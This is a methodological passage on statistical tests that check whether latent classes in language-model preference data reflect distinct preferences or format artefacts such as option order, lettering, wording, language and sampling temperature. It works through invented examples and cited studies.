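|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 640 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.006 |

In this example, a single utility generated all the simulated datasets, yet 95% of them give two or fewer classes, so finding two classes in the real data is not evidence of two sets of preferences. Three classes would have been borderline, and four would have been hard to explain with this null model.

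Even when the number of classes is uninformative, how clearly they separate can still be informative. Suppose the real classes have an entropy of 0.90, but only three of the 640 simulated two-class sets reach that value. Order and letter effects of the estimated size would then rarely produce groups this distinct. The researcher should choose the statistic in advance, because testing several makes a false positive more likely.

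The result also depends on how realistic the null model is. If some options have noisier utilities than others, the simulation needs separate variances, as in the Thurstonian model. If several questions are asked in the same conversation, it needs to let earlier answers affect later ones. Without these features, real data with only one class could still show stronger evidence of multiple classes than the simulated data. But too much flexibility can make the test miss real classes. For example, a null model that gives each session its own response bias could reproduce the answers of two groups with different traits on forward-keyed items.

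Chawla and colleagues used part of this procedure. They simulated 1,000 datasets from a single ordering, but used them to test for violations of transitivity, not to check how many components a fitted mixture would have. They did refit the mixture to other synthetic data, but they generated that data from the mixture model itself, so it contained no order or letter effects.

### Results that count against the classes

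One warning sign is that the placebos yield as many classes as the real items. For a fair comparison, both sets need the same number of items, formats and draws, because a short placebo set may support fewer classes simply for lack of data. In a pairwise study with 50 real options, the researcher could use 50 meaningless strings. If the mixture finds three components among the strings and three among moral dilemmas, the number three is no evidence of three moral outlooks. (Chawla and colleagues also found several components on some factual questions.)

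A more serious failure is that classes learned on placebos predict class membership on real items. To test this, the researcher includes both kinds of item in every session, asks each question in its own copy of the opening, and fits the two sets separately. In this invented example with 200 sessions, the match is close:

| Class on placebo items | Cautious on real items | Bold on real items |
|---|---|---|
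| Mostly answers "A" | 88 | 12 |
| Mostly answers "B" | 14 | 86 |

A session's placebo class correctly predicts its class on the real items in 174 sessions (87%), while always guessing "cautious" would be right in 51%. The cautious and bold classes therefore largely reflect something that also affects choices between items that have no content. Shuffling the placebo classes across sessions shows how much agreement to expect by chance.

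The two failures can occur separately. Suppose the real items yield four classes, one for each combination of two sets of preferences and two letter habits, while the placebos yield only two, one for each habit. The placebo classes still predict part of the membership on real items. The researcher should discount the split by letter habit and examine the split by preference further. Placebos might also yield as many classes as the real items without predicting which sessions belong together. The number of classes is then uninformative, but the habits measured by the placebos don't explain which sessions belong to which class.

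The membership test requires several linked answers per session. If each comparison runs in its own fresh context, researchers can compare only the number and shape of the components.

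## Testing whether the classes mean the same across wordings and orders

Classes that a placebo run can't reproduce may still depend on how the researcher phrased the questions. Suppose one wording yields a class that chooses the safe option 90% of the time, and another yields a class that chooses it 60% of the time. A researcher who calls both classes "cautious" is using one name for two different patterns. Psychologists face the same problem when they test whether a questionnaire works the same way for men and women, or in two languages.

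### Measurement invariance

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a definition that the psychologist William Meredith gave in 1993. Let X be the answers to a test, ξ the unobserved trait, g a group of respondents and F the distribution of the answers. The test is measurement invariant if

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

for every trait level and every group. Two equally anxious people should have the same chance of agreeing with an item, whether they read it in English or in Spanish. Sühr and colleagues call this a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. Weaker versions exist, such as metric invariance, which requires only that each item be equally sensitive to the trait in every group.

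In a latent class model, the class takes the place of the trait and the format takes the place of the group. Because of local independence, the condition can be written for one item at a time:

P(yj | class k, format f) = P(yj | class k)

Within each class, the probability of each answer must stay the same when the wording or the order of the options changes. The researcher first has to code answers by content, as "risky" or "safe", rather than by label, as "A" or "B".

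The condition doesn't require the classes to be equally common in every format. Vermunt and Magidson (2021), in *How to perform three-step latent class analysis*, use a model that makes the distinction clear. In the notation used here, it is

P(y1, …, yJ | f) = Σk P(k | f) × P(y1 | k, f) × … × P(yJ | k, f)

The format f can affect the class shares P(k | f), the answer probabilities P(yj | k, f), or both. Invariance removes f only from the answer probabilities. In this invented example, a new wording raises the overall rate of safe choices from 55% to 69% in either of two ways:

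| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 if shares change | Wording 2 if probabilities change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cautious sessions | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Safe choices, cautious class | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Safe choices, bold class | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Safe choices overall | 55% | 69% | 69% |

If only the shares change, the two patterns are the same as before and the model follows the cautious one more often, which can be a real effect of the wording on membership. If the probabilities change, the "bold" class picks the safe option twice as often as before, so it is no longer the same class. In that case, an analyst who compared only the shares would find 50% both times and conclude that nothing had changed.

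### Direct effects and extra classes

A direct effect is an influence of the format on answers among members of the same class. Psychometricians also call it differential item functioning. If a statistical model leaves out direct effects, it often needs extra classes to account for them.

Suppose an AI has one set of preferences and answers ten yes/no questions per session. Half of 1,000 sessions use one wording throughout and half use another. On five of the questions, the AI answers yes 80% of the time under the first wording and 40% under the second. The wording makes no difference to the other five. Across the pooled sessions, any two of the affected answers have a covariance of (0.8 − 0.4)²/4 = 0.04, so a single class no longer fits. Adding a second class raises 2 log L by about 220. The extra class adds 11 parameters, which carry a BIC penalty of 11 × log 1,000, or about 76. BIC therefore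 selects two classes, although they only reflect the two wordings.

The analyst could instead keep one class and let the five answers depend on the wording. This raises 2 log L by about 863, while the penalty for the five added parameters is only 35. The model fits much better and leaves nothing for a second class to explain.

Bauer, Cole and Hussong (2019), in *Assessing the Robustness of Mixture Models to Measurement Noninvariance*, report that earlier research had shown that omitting direct effects can lead analysts to extract too many classes. Kim and Wang (2017), in *Class Enumeration and Parameter Recovery of Growth Mixture Modeling*, explain how a spurious class could arise in models that group people by how they change over time. If people in different classes use a questionnaire differently and the analyst assumes they don't, differences in how they answer can look like differences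 in development. In Kim and Wang's simulations, the estimated profiles were biased even when the analysis found the correct number of classes.

If the format affects answers to only one item, it can't create an extra class in pooled data, because an association requires at least two items. But one item may be enough if the analyst uses the format to predict class membership and leaves out its direct effect on that item. The statistical model can then explain the shift only by changing the class shares, which would also change the predicted answers to every other item. If the observed answers to those items haven't changed, the statistical model needs a new class that differs mainly on the affected item. Vermunt and Magidson therefore advise choosing the number of classes before adding such predictors.

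Omitting direct effects also distorts comparisons of class shares. Vermunt and Magidson constructed a population with three classes, six yes/no items and two groups. Membership in one group rather than the other changed the log-odds of being in class 2 rather than class 1 by −1, and the log-odds of being in class 3 rather than class 1 by +1. Group membership also had direct effects of 1 on two items, on the log-odds scale. Ignoring these direct effects changed the estimated group effects on class membership to −1.28 and +0.72, errors of roughly 30%. The size of the error depends on how many items are affected, how strongly and in which direction.

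### Checking that paraphrases mean the same

Reversing a question's options doesn't change its meaning, but paraphrasing it might. "Would you risk $50 for a chance of winning $120?" and "Would you gamble $50 for a chance of winning $120?" describe the same bet, but "gamble" can sound disapproving. If answers to the two versions differ, the cause may be this difference in meaning rather than a failure of invariance.

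Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, had GPT-5 rephrase three questionnaires, on sexism, racism and morality, and two researchers corrected the results by hand. The team then gave the original and rephrased versions to 150 people in the United States. People change some of their answers when the wording changes, so the team used human consistency as the benchmark for AI models. They counted a model as unreliable only if its consistency was more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the first quartile of the human data, which is the usual boundary for outliers and a generous limit. The people answered both versions in one sitting, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

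Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, paraphrased a political questionnaire by machine-translating it into German and back, which left them little room to choose favourable wordings. Nine of the 62 English items came back unchanged. Before seeing any responses, the researchers separately compared the official Spanish version with the English one and flagged ten items for possible changes in meaning. These ten accounted for 17% of the total Spanish–English difference on economic questions and 22% on social ones, and removing them didn't reverse any of the well-supported shifts.

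Researchers should follow the same sequence and record their judgements of meaning before collecting answers. Otherwise, they may decide that a paraphrase was faulty because it produced an inconvenient result. For each pair, two reviewers can independently judge whether a reasonable person could answer yes to one version and no to the other. For translations, comparing word counts is a quick way to find pairs that need a closer look. *GYROval* compared 225 English scenarios with their Russian translations in this way and found five pairs with unusual ratios. One translation had less than a third as many words as the original, which could mean that something is missing.

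### Comparing the classes

The researcher first fits models with one, two, three and more classes separately to the sessions with each wording, then checks whether BIC selects the same number of classes for both. Both sets should have the same number of sessions, since BIC tends to select fewer classes in small samples. If the number of classes still differs, the classes don't correspond one to one, and the researcher should report that the number depends on the wording.

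If the numbers agree, the researcher has to match the classes, because the software numbers them arbitrarily. Here is an invented example with three items, showing the probability of a safe choice:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1, class 1 | 90% | 85% | 80% | 60% |
| Wording 1, class 2 | 20% | 30% | 25% | 40% |
| Wording 2, class 1 | 25% | 30% | 20% | 55% |
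| Wording 2, class 2 | 88% | 80% | 84% | 45% |

Pairing classes with the same number across the two wordings gives an average difference of 59.5 percentage points per item. Pairing class 1 of each wording with class 2 of the other reduces the difference to 3.5 points, so this is the correct match. Pairing the classes by size would have given the wrong match.

The researcher then fits both formats together in two ways. The free model gives each format its own answer probabilities, and the equal model uses the same probabilities in both. The class shares can differ between formats in either case. Tsaousis, Sideridis and AlGhamdi (2020), in *Measurement Invariance and Differential Item Functioning Across Gender*, describe this as the basic test of invariance for latent classes. The test statistic is

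G² = 2 × (log L of the free model − log L of the equal model)

With two classes, ten yes/no items and two formats, the free model has 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 answer probabilities, 20 more than the equal model. If invariance holds, G² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, which exceeds 31.4 only 5% of the time. A test at the 5% level would therefore reject invariance if G² were 45 but not if it were 27.

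If the test doesn't reject the equal model, the researcher can test whether the class shares are equal too. For two classes in two formats, requiring equal shares removes one more parameter, so the cutoff is 3.84. Running this test first would be a mistake, because a share has no clear meaning until the classes are known to be the same.

*Advancing a cross-cultural understanding of teacher perceptions of school climate* reports a failed test. The researchers found four classes of teachers in each of three samples, from the United States, Finland and Shanghai, but the equality constraints made the fit significantly worse, so they analysed each sample separately. The four classes were not the same in every sample. In Finland, 25.3% of teachers belonged to a "negative discipline" class that did not appear in the other two.

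The chi-squared approximation is unreliable when probabilities are close to 0 or 1, as they often are with language models, which tend to give the same answer every time. The researcher can instead compare the real G² with values from datasets simulated under the equal model, as in the simulated placebo. The test also assumes that the sessions in the two formats are independent. If a branching design gives each opening both wordings, the researcher should enter each opening once, with 20 answers, rather than as two sessions of ten answers.

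### Finding the affected items

A failed overall test doesn't identify which answers changed. Tsaousis and colleagues distinguish uniform direct effects, which are the same in every class, from non-uniform ones, which depend on the class. Researchers usually measure these effects in log-odds, so a uniform effect can look uneven in percentages. Between two formats, a log-odds shift of 1 could lower the probability of an answer from 62% to 38% in a class that is undecided about the item, but only from 97% to 92% in a class that strongly favours that answer.

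This gives two steps between the equal model and the free one. For two classes, ten items and two formats, the sequence is:

| What the format may change | Parameters added to the equal model | 5% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| All items by the same amount | 1 | 3.8 |
| Each item by its own amount, the same in both classes | 10 | 18.3 |
| Each item by its own amount in each class | 20 | 31.4 |

The one-parameter version suits option order, since a habit of picking the first slot should affect every item. If the researcher randomised the order separately for each item, order enters the model as an item-level variable rather than a session-level one. Wording is more likely to need the ten-parameter version, because some paraphrases may be clumsy and others harmless.

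Bivariate residuals can locate individual direct effects. Each one measures the association between a format and an item that the classes do not explain. Vermunt and Magidson treat values above 3 as a sign of a direct effect. They applied this rule to survey data with five yes/no questions on political involvement and tolerance of protest, checking each question against gender, education and age. Two of the 15 residuals exceeded 3, both for age (4.35 and 4.53).

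Allowing for these two effects changed the conclusions. Before the correction, the oldest respondents had about the same odds of high political involvement as the youngest, but afterwards their odds were 2.2 times as high. However, a chi-squared statistic with one degree of freedom exceeds 3 about 8% of the time by chance, so 15 residuals would produce roughly one false alarm on average. Someone studying a language model can usually check a flagged item on new draws.

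Once the affected items are known, the researcher can delete them or keep them and model their direct effects. Vermunt and Magidson note that deletion is common in educational testing, but latent class studies usually have too few items to spare. Keeping the affected items gives partial invariance, in which some answer probabilities differ between formats and the rest stay equal. The equal items let the researcher match the classes across formats. If every item differs, the researcher can't tell from the data alone whether the same two classes are answering differently or two different classes have replaced them.

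Many items can be affected. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested this with questions that have correct answers. On average, 48.3% of items in MGSM, a set of maths problems, functioned differently in another language than in English. The figure was 31.8% for MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. On the flagged items in both benchmarks, the chance of a correct answer shifted by roughly 38 percentage points. These figures come from tests of ability, so they don't predict how often questions about values would shift, but they show that it is unsafe to assume most translated items can serve as anchors.

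Researchers often want to relate the classes to something else, such as the model's behaviour on another task. They can use a three-step method that Vermunt and Magidson adapted for direct effects:

1. Fit the classes, including the format's effects on both class shares and the affected items.
2. Assign each session to a class, using its format as well as its answers.
3. Relate the assigned classes to the outside variable, with a separate correction for misclassification in each format.

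The corrections have to differ because an item may separate the classes well in one wording but poorly in another, where it leads to more errors. Leaving out this adjustment brought back nearly all the bias in the constructed example. The method works best with one or two factors that have direct effects. Two orders, two letter assignments and four wordings would require 16 corrections, and Vermunt and Magidson recommend using a single model for everything in such cases. Three-step methods may also perform poorly when the entropy index is below 0.5.

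### Setting the tolerance in advance

With enough data, an invariance test will reject invariance over differences too small to matter. Suppose a model chooses the safe option 50% of the time under one wording and 51% under another. With 1,000 independent draws per wording, the chi-squared statistic is about 0.2, far below the 3.84 cutoff. With 20,000 draws per wording it is 4.0, so the same difference is statistically significant. Tsaousis and colleagues found gender effects on several items of a university admission test taken by over 6,000 students, but most of the effects were negligible in size. This situation will be common with language models because it is easy to collect many draws from them.

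Before collecting data, the researcher should decide how large a difference between formats would matter, such as five percentage points for any item in any class. The researcher then calculates a 90% confidence interval for each difference and accepts invariance only if every interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. Under this rule, a small study's failure to find a difference does not count as proof that there is none. For answers near 50%, passing would take about 540 sessions per class and format, even if the observed difference were exactly zero.

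The researcher can also set a second limit, on how many sessions change class when they are assigned with the free model instead of the equal model. If two items shift by eight points each but only 1% of sessions change class, the classes may still be usable, as long as the report lists the two items.

Neither limit helps if the analyst counts the wrong units. *GYROval* had most of its models answer 225 scenarios 30 times each at temperature zero, where repeated answers are nearly identical. Treating all 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5. Likewise, the sample size in a branching design is the number of openings, not the number of calls.

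### Reversed scales, new wordings and other languages

Most evidence on language models concerns changes in answers and scores, which are easier to measure than changes in classes. Jung and colleagues tested 17 models and measured how many answers stayed the same after each change of format. For most models, consistency under paraphrasing was within the human range. Most models also kept at least 75% of their answers on average when the prompt ended with a question mark instead of a colon. Reversing the answer scale so that "strongly agree" came first had a much larger effect. Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% of its answers on the racism questionnaire, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism questionnaire.

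Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because the models ran at their default temperatures. The punctuation test roughly measures this ordinary variation, which is too small to explain the 19% and 28% figures.

In *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes, reversing the options raised the average score by just 0.03 on closed questions and lowered it by 0.03 on open ones, and both intervals included zero. This may still be compatible with the earlier result, because the scores are averaged across models and the questionnaires contain statements worded in opposite directions. A habit of choosing one end of the scale could largely cancel out in the average and still affect the classes.

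Paraphrasing the questions is not a sufficient test either. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small models with up to 14 billion parameters, assigning each model five personas. They wrote five equivalent versions of the persona description, the task instruction, the item and the option symbols. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols moved the answers further than rewording the item or the persona. For a substantial share of items, these supposedly irrelevant changes explained more of the variation than the choice of persona. Larger models may be less sensitive, but an invariance test that varies only the questions would miss such effects in any model.

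Changing the language can have an even larger effect. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis, in English, Spanish and French. They asked each question in a fresh context and repeated the questionnaire four times. On the economic axis, GPT-3.5 scored −5.65 in English, well to the left, and −0.87 in French. GPT-5.2 moved further left, from −5.71 in English to −7.43 in French. Four or five of the ten pairwise rankings of models reversed from English to Spanish or French, although some of those models had been almost tied.

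With independent machine translations, 12 of the 13 shifts that didn't depend on a few particular questions kept their direction and remained robust. The shifts were less stable when the questionnaires were paraphrased. GPT-3.5's economic shift between English and Spanish fell from +2.13 to −0.03, while Qwen-2.5's went from zero to −1.47. The researchers conclude that the scores depend on the language and the version of the questionnaire together, and they don't claim to have run a full test of measurement invariance. They also cite Weeber and colleagues, who found few differences between five European languages using statements from voting advice tools.

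The study fitted no latent classes, but if someone pooled English and French questionnaires completed by GPT-3.5 and treated each one as a session, a class model could return a left-wing class and a centrist class.

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, found that models' profiles were stable but depended on language. They gave nine models seven questionnaires (157 items in total) five times each in Chinese and English. A classifier trained on some of the runs used the item answers from another run to identify which model had produced it, with 81–83% accuracy. When they trained the classifier on one language and tested it on the other, accuracy was at most 78% from English to Chinese and 73% from Chinese to English. Random guessing would be 11% accurate.

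High repeatability in one language therefore doesn't establish invariance, since a model can answer consistently within Chinese and within English but give different answers in the two languages. The successful identification across languages does show that part of each profile carries over.

Even with up to five attempts, the models also failed to give a usable answer on 17.2% of items in English and 9.5% in Chinese. The rates varied by model, and Kimi-K2's were 34.1% and 6.5%. An analyst who dropped these items would be comparing classes on different sets of questions, so the invariance test should cover non-answers too. Shao and colleagues also tried a second prompt, but they collected those data in June 2026, two months after the first set. Differences between the results for the two prompts may therefore partly reflect changes to the models.

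### How much invariance a comparison needs

Some researchers consider strict invariance an unreasonable standard. *GYROval* describes a dispute in cross-cultural psychology in which Welzel and colleagues call non-invariance an overstated problem, while Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring it distorts the conclusions. Even well-established surveys can fail the test. Sokolov analyzed Welzel's index of emancipative values, which covers attitudes such as support for equality and free choice, and found that only one part of it was equivalent across countries. If surveys of people can't meet the standard, it may seem pointless to demand it of language models.

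*GYROval*'s results give this objection some support. Its scores for cultural values shifted by more than 20% of the scale as the role, topic, language or temperature changed, but the models kept broadly the same rank order. A stable ranking may be enough for someone who only wants to know which of two models gives more secular answers.

But a ranking can be stable merely because some models favor options in a certain position. *GYROval* kept the options in a fixed order after a pilot found no substantial order effects, though records of the pilot's size and results are missing. The option that counted toward the score came second in 129 of the 141 items where an automated check could identify it. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore score higher in every role, topic and language.

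The ranking argument also doesn't extend to naming classes. A ranking uses only the order of the scores, but a researcher names a class by looking at its answer probabilities. If those probabilities change with the wording, the evidence for the name changes too. Exact equality is still unnecessary, and partial invariance may be enough if the stable items are the ones that justify the name. Suppose eight of ten items are about health and stay within the limit, while the other two are about money and exceed it. The researcher could still describe the class as cautious about health, but not as financially cautious.

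## Checking whether class membership follows content or format

The invariance test compares how members of a class answer under different formats, but it allows the share of sessions in each class to differ, so classes can pass even when format alone determines membership. In the earlier example, a habit of picking the first option produced a risk-seeking class under one order of the options and a risk-averse class under the other. Those two classes fit both orders exactly, with every session in one class under the first order and in the other class under the second. Fitting each format separately would hint at this, since each would need only one class, but checking which sessions belong to which class is more direct.

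### Tabulating membership against format

The researcher starts with a table of class membership for each format factor. Here are two invented studies with 400 sessions each:

| | Bold class | Cautious class |
|---|---|---|
| **Study 1**, risky option first | 190 | 10 |
| **Study 1**, risky option second | 10 | 190 |
| **Study 2**, risky option first | 104 | 96 |
| **Study 2**, risky option second | 98 | 102 |

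For a two-by-two table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the phi coefficient measures the association:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The correlation between membership in the "bold" class and the risky option being listed first is 0.90 in Study 1, so membership there indicates little more than that the risky option came first. In Study 2 the correlation is 0.03, well within the range of about ±0.10 that chance would usually produce with 400 sessions.

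Each entry in the table should be a sum of posterior probabilities rather than a count of sessions assigned to their most likely class. Suppose there are 200 risky-first sessions, each with a 55% probability of being bold, and 200 risky-second sessions, each with a 45% probability. Assigning each session to its most likely class would put all the risky-first sessions in the bold class and all the risky-second sessions in the other, giving an association of 1. Summing the probabilities gives 110 and 90 in one row and 90 and 110 in the other, an association of 0.10.

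Summed probabilities understate the association when the classes overlap. If the model assigns truly bold sessions an average 80% probability of being bold, and truly cautious sessions 20%, the table shows only 60% of the real difference in shares, so a real gap of 40 points would appear as 24.

A small association with each factor alone can also hide an interaction. In this invented example, each cell contains 100 sessions and shows how many are bold:

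| | Risky option listed first | Risky option listed second |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky option has the letter A** | 95 | 5 |
| **Risky option has the letter B** | 5 | 95 |

Half the sessions in each row and each column are bold, so membership has no association with order or with letter. But it has an association of 0.90 with alphabetical order, because the list runs from A to B in both cells with 95 bold sessions and from B to A in the other two.

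Researchers with enough sessions can tabulate class membership against every combination of formats. Otherwise, they can train a simple classifier, such as a decision tree, on half the sessions to predict membership from the logged format features, then test it on the other half. A moderate association between format and membership doesn't prove that a class is an artefact, because a wording can make a real pattern more common. The remaining tests help to distinguish artefacts from real patterns.

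### Exchanging the contents

In the second test, the two options trade places while the letters, slots and wording stay the same. The researcher first assigns sessions to classes using their original answers. Then, in new copies of the same openings, the researcher asks the questions again with the contents exchanged. Suppose the risky option was originally always A and one class chose it 90% of the time. The prediction depends on what the class follows:

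| The class follows | "A" before | "A" after | Risky before | Risky after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Slot or letter | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Both | 90% | 60% | 90% | 40% |

The researcher should write down the prediction for each class beforehand and keep each session's original class assignment. Refitting the classes to both sets of answers would only produce mirrored profiles for the sessions whose answers follow the slot.

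When a class follows both content and format, log-odds can separate the two influences. The log-odds of answering "A" are 2.20 before the options are exchanged and 0.41 after. Half the difference, 0.90, measures the preference for the risky option, and half the sum, 1.30, measures the habit of answering "A". *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses the same half-difference to remove position effects from choices between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (how widely the return varies).

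The exchange has to include some close choices. For seven open-weight models, the researchers swapped the positions of the two portfolios in 180 pairs of each of three kinds and counted how often a model chose the same slot both times. This never happened in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had a higher return and less risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where the higher return came with more risk, and in 42% where the researchers had matched the portfolios in estimated utility. The paper's main text describes position bias as having no economic consequence because it appears only between identical portfolios. The 14% figure contradicts this, since those portfolios differed in both return and risk.

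### Varying the content by degrees

If a class follows content, its preference for an option should also rise steadily as one feature of that option improves. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whole models this way in *Incoherent Values*. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' dataset and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three less desirable and three more desirable versions of each. After checks with a second model, GPT-5.5, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. They then compared every step with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times, presenting the pair in each order in half the trials.

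If a model prefers a statement more as the statement improves, the statement's win rate against a fixed alternative should never fall from one step of a ladder to the next. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the win-rate curves met this condition (range 10.1% to 80.1%). A statistical test found an upward trend in 77.2% of the curves. When the models compared two steps of one ladder directly, they agreed about which was better 97.3% of the time, so disagreement about the ladders can't explain most of the drops in win rate.

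Sampling noise may explain some of them. If the true win rates at two neighbouring steps are 50% and 55%, and each step has 20 independent trials, the step with the higher rate will win fewer trials than the other about 32% of the time. But Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, where noise matters less.

Several coherent subagents wouldn't explain the reversals either if their shares stayed the same at every step. Each subagent's win rate would rise or stay level from step to step, and so would their weighted average. For subagents to explain the reversals, their shares would have to change with the wording of the steps.

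The condition is also too easy to pass in one respect. A model that always answers "A" wins exactly half its trials at every step when the orders are balanced, so its curve never falls and it gets a perfect score. A class therefore has to show a rise as well as an absence of reversals. This invented example offers three classes a choice between $50 for certain and a 50% chance of a prize, with the orders balanced. The table shows how often each class gambles:

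| Prize | $80 | $100 | $120 | $140 | $160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold class | 38% | 62% | 82% | 92% | 97% |
| Cautious class | 3% | 8% | 18% | 38% | 62% |
| Letter class | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The bold class is indifferent between taking and refusing the gamble when the prize is about $90, and the cautious class when it is about $150. These indifference points are better evidence of different attitudes to risk than overall gambling rates are, because a habit of picking one letter can also change those rates if the gamble appears under one letter more often than the other.

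To measure the response, the researcher can adapt a regression that Ajayi and colleagues fitted to each ladder:

log-odds of choosing step t over statement c = α + β(t − 4) + γc

Here β is the effect of moving up one step, and γc accounts for how hard each comparison statement is to beat. A separate β for each class would show which classes respond to content. Ajayi and colleagues fitted the regression to 80% of the step–statement pairs and predicted the rest. They measured accuracy as how often a trial that the ladder statement won had a higher predicted probability of winning than one it lost. Average accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 66.4% after they shuffled the step labels. The shuffled figure is above 50% because the comparison statements alone help predict the result, so 50% would have been the wrong baseline.

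### Coherent choices that depend on format

Responding to content in an orderly way doesn't make a model insensitive to format. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026) measured the two separately in twelve models that answered with a single letter and no prior reasoning. All the indices in this selection of its results have a maximum of 1:

| Model | Prefers a clearly better portfolio | Avoids cycles | Treats identical portfolios equally | Ignores a worse third option |
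|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

On the first two indices, which concern content, all twelve models preferred portfolios with a higher return and less risk, and they rarely produced cycles. The last two indices concern features that should make no difference. An index of 0 for identical portfolios means the model always chose the same slot, and 0.836 corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42. For the last index, the researchers added a third portfolio worse than both of the others and measured how the odds between the original two changed. A value of 0.122 corresponds to a 15-fold change.

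Pooling two-option and three-option sessions could therefore split Gemma's answers into two classes. Both classes would prefer higher returns and lower risk, and both might pass the graded test, even though class membership depended on the number of options. So a class that responds to content still has to pass the membership test.

The study also suggests a way to check that the tests can recognise real classes. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to specific levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045 on the study's scale, then estimated those levels at 0.00009 and 0.00456 from choices outside the training data. A dataset that mixes sessions from two such copies contains two known sets of preferences. If the tests reject those classes, the tests are too strict or the sessions are too short.

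### Predicting answers in an unseen format

In the fourth test, the researcher fits the classes to answers from some formats and predicts the answers in another. With four wordings, the researcher fits the classes to three, estimates each session's class from its answers under those three, and predicts its answers under the fourth. Chawla and colleagues tested predictions on held-out pairs, which is easier because the held-out answers come from formats already used to fit the statistical model.

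The comparison model should be a single utility with order and letter terms, like the null model in the simulated placebo. Without those terms, the latent class model could score better just by absorbing the format effects. Log loss is a suitable score. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the statistical model gave to the actual answer, so lower values are better.

Suppose two equally common classes choose the safe option 90% and 10% of the time, and the researcher knows which class each session belongs to. The single utility predicts 50% for everyone. The log loss then depends on what happens under the new wording:

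| Statistical model | Sessions keep their patterns | Every session chooses at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| One utility with format terms | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the patterns don't carry over, the classes do much worse than the single utility because their confident predictions are wrong half the time.

Holding out a wording doesn't test for letter habits, because they may well be the same in every wording. The researcher should hold out part of each suspected factor in turn. For order and letters, the researcher can fit the statistical models to three of the four crossed versions and predict the choices in the fourth.

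Even a single set of preferences may not transfer well between wordings. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* estimated risk aversion under three versions of its prompt. Gemma 4's estimate stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050, but Ministral 3 8B's was 0.0114 under the main prompt and 0.0043 under both of the others. These estimates imply that Ministral, offered one portfolio with a 10% return and a 40% standard deviation and another with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation, would choose the riskier one 22% of the time under the main prompt and 45% under either of the others. So if the classes predict choices poorly under a new wording, that is informative only when compared with how well the single utility predicts them.

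Changing the type of question is a harder test. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked two types of question: what is the most the person would pay for an item, and how much would the price of one offer have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another?

Suppose the person would pay up to $300 for a flight that costs $250 and up to $380 for one that costs $300. The flights are worth $50 and $80 more than their prices, so the person would be indifferent between them if the second cost $30 more. For flights, apartments and hotels, Ford and colleagues found large, persistent departures from such equations, particularly between the two types of question.

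This result isn't evidence of several subagents. If the AI switched among several utilities in fixed proportions, their average would itself be a utility, and the average answers would satisfy the same equations. A mixture could explain the result only if its proportions depended on the type of question.

### Classes that differ only in consistency

Two classes can pass all four tests even if they rank the options in the same order. Suppose one class has Bradley–Terry scores of 1, 0 and −1 for three options, and the other has scores of 2, 0 and −2. Sessions in the first class choose the higher-scoring of two neighbouring options 73% of the time, and sessions in the second do so 88% of the time. Membership may still be unrelated to format, choices in both classes may follow the content when it moves, and knowing a session's class may improve predictions in a new format.

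Differences in temperature can produce this exact pattern. When a language model samples a one-letter answer, the probability of each letter is proportional to exp(u/τ), where u is the model's score for that letter and τ is the temperature. Halving the temperature therefore doubles every difference in u/τ between letters. If half the sessions ran at a temperature of 1 and half at 0.5, one set of preferences would generate both classes.

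Reasoning can have a similar but less exact effect. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* separates risk aversion from a scale parameter, which measures how strongly differences in utility affect the choice. When four models explained their reasoning before answering, the scale parameter rose in all four (from 0.04 to 0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B), while risk aversion fell in two and rose in two.

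Researchers who study human choices have long known about this problem. *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument* warns that traditional latent class models can confuse differences in people's preferences with differences in the amount of error in their choices. According to *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, some researchers have argued that much of the apparent variation in people's tastes comes from some people choosing more randomly than others.

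The scale-adjusted latent class model, which Jay Magidson and Jeroen Vermunt introduced in 2007, allows for both. Each unit belongs to a taste class m and a scale class s. For pairwise choices, the model is

P(i over j | m, s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λs(θmi − θmj)))

Members of a taste class share the relative sizes of the scores, and λs sets how consistently members of a scale class choose according to those scores. *Preference heterogeneity in health valuation* used this kind of model to separate people's tastes from their uncertainty when they compared health states.

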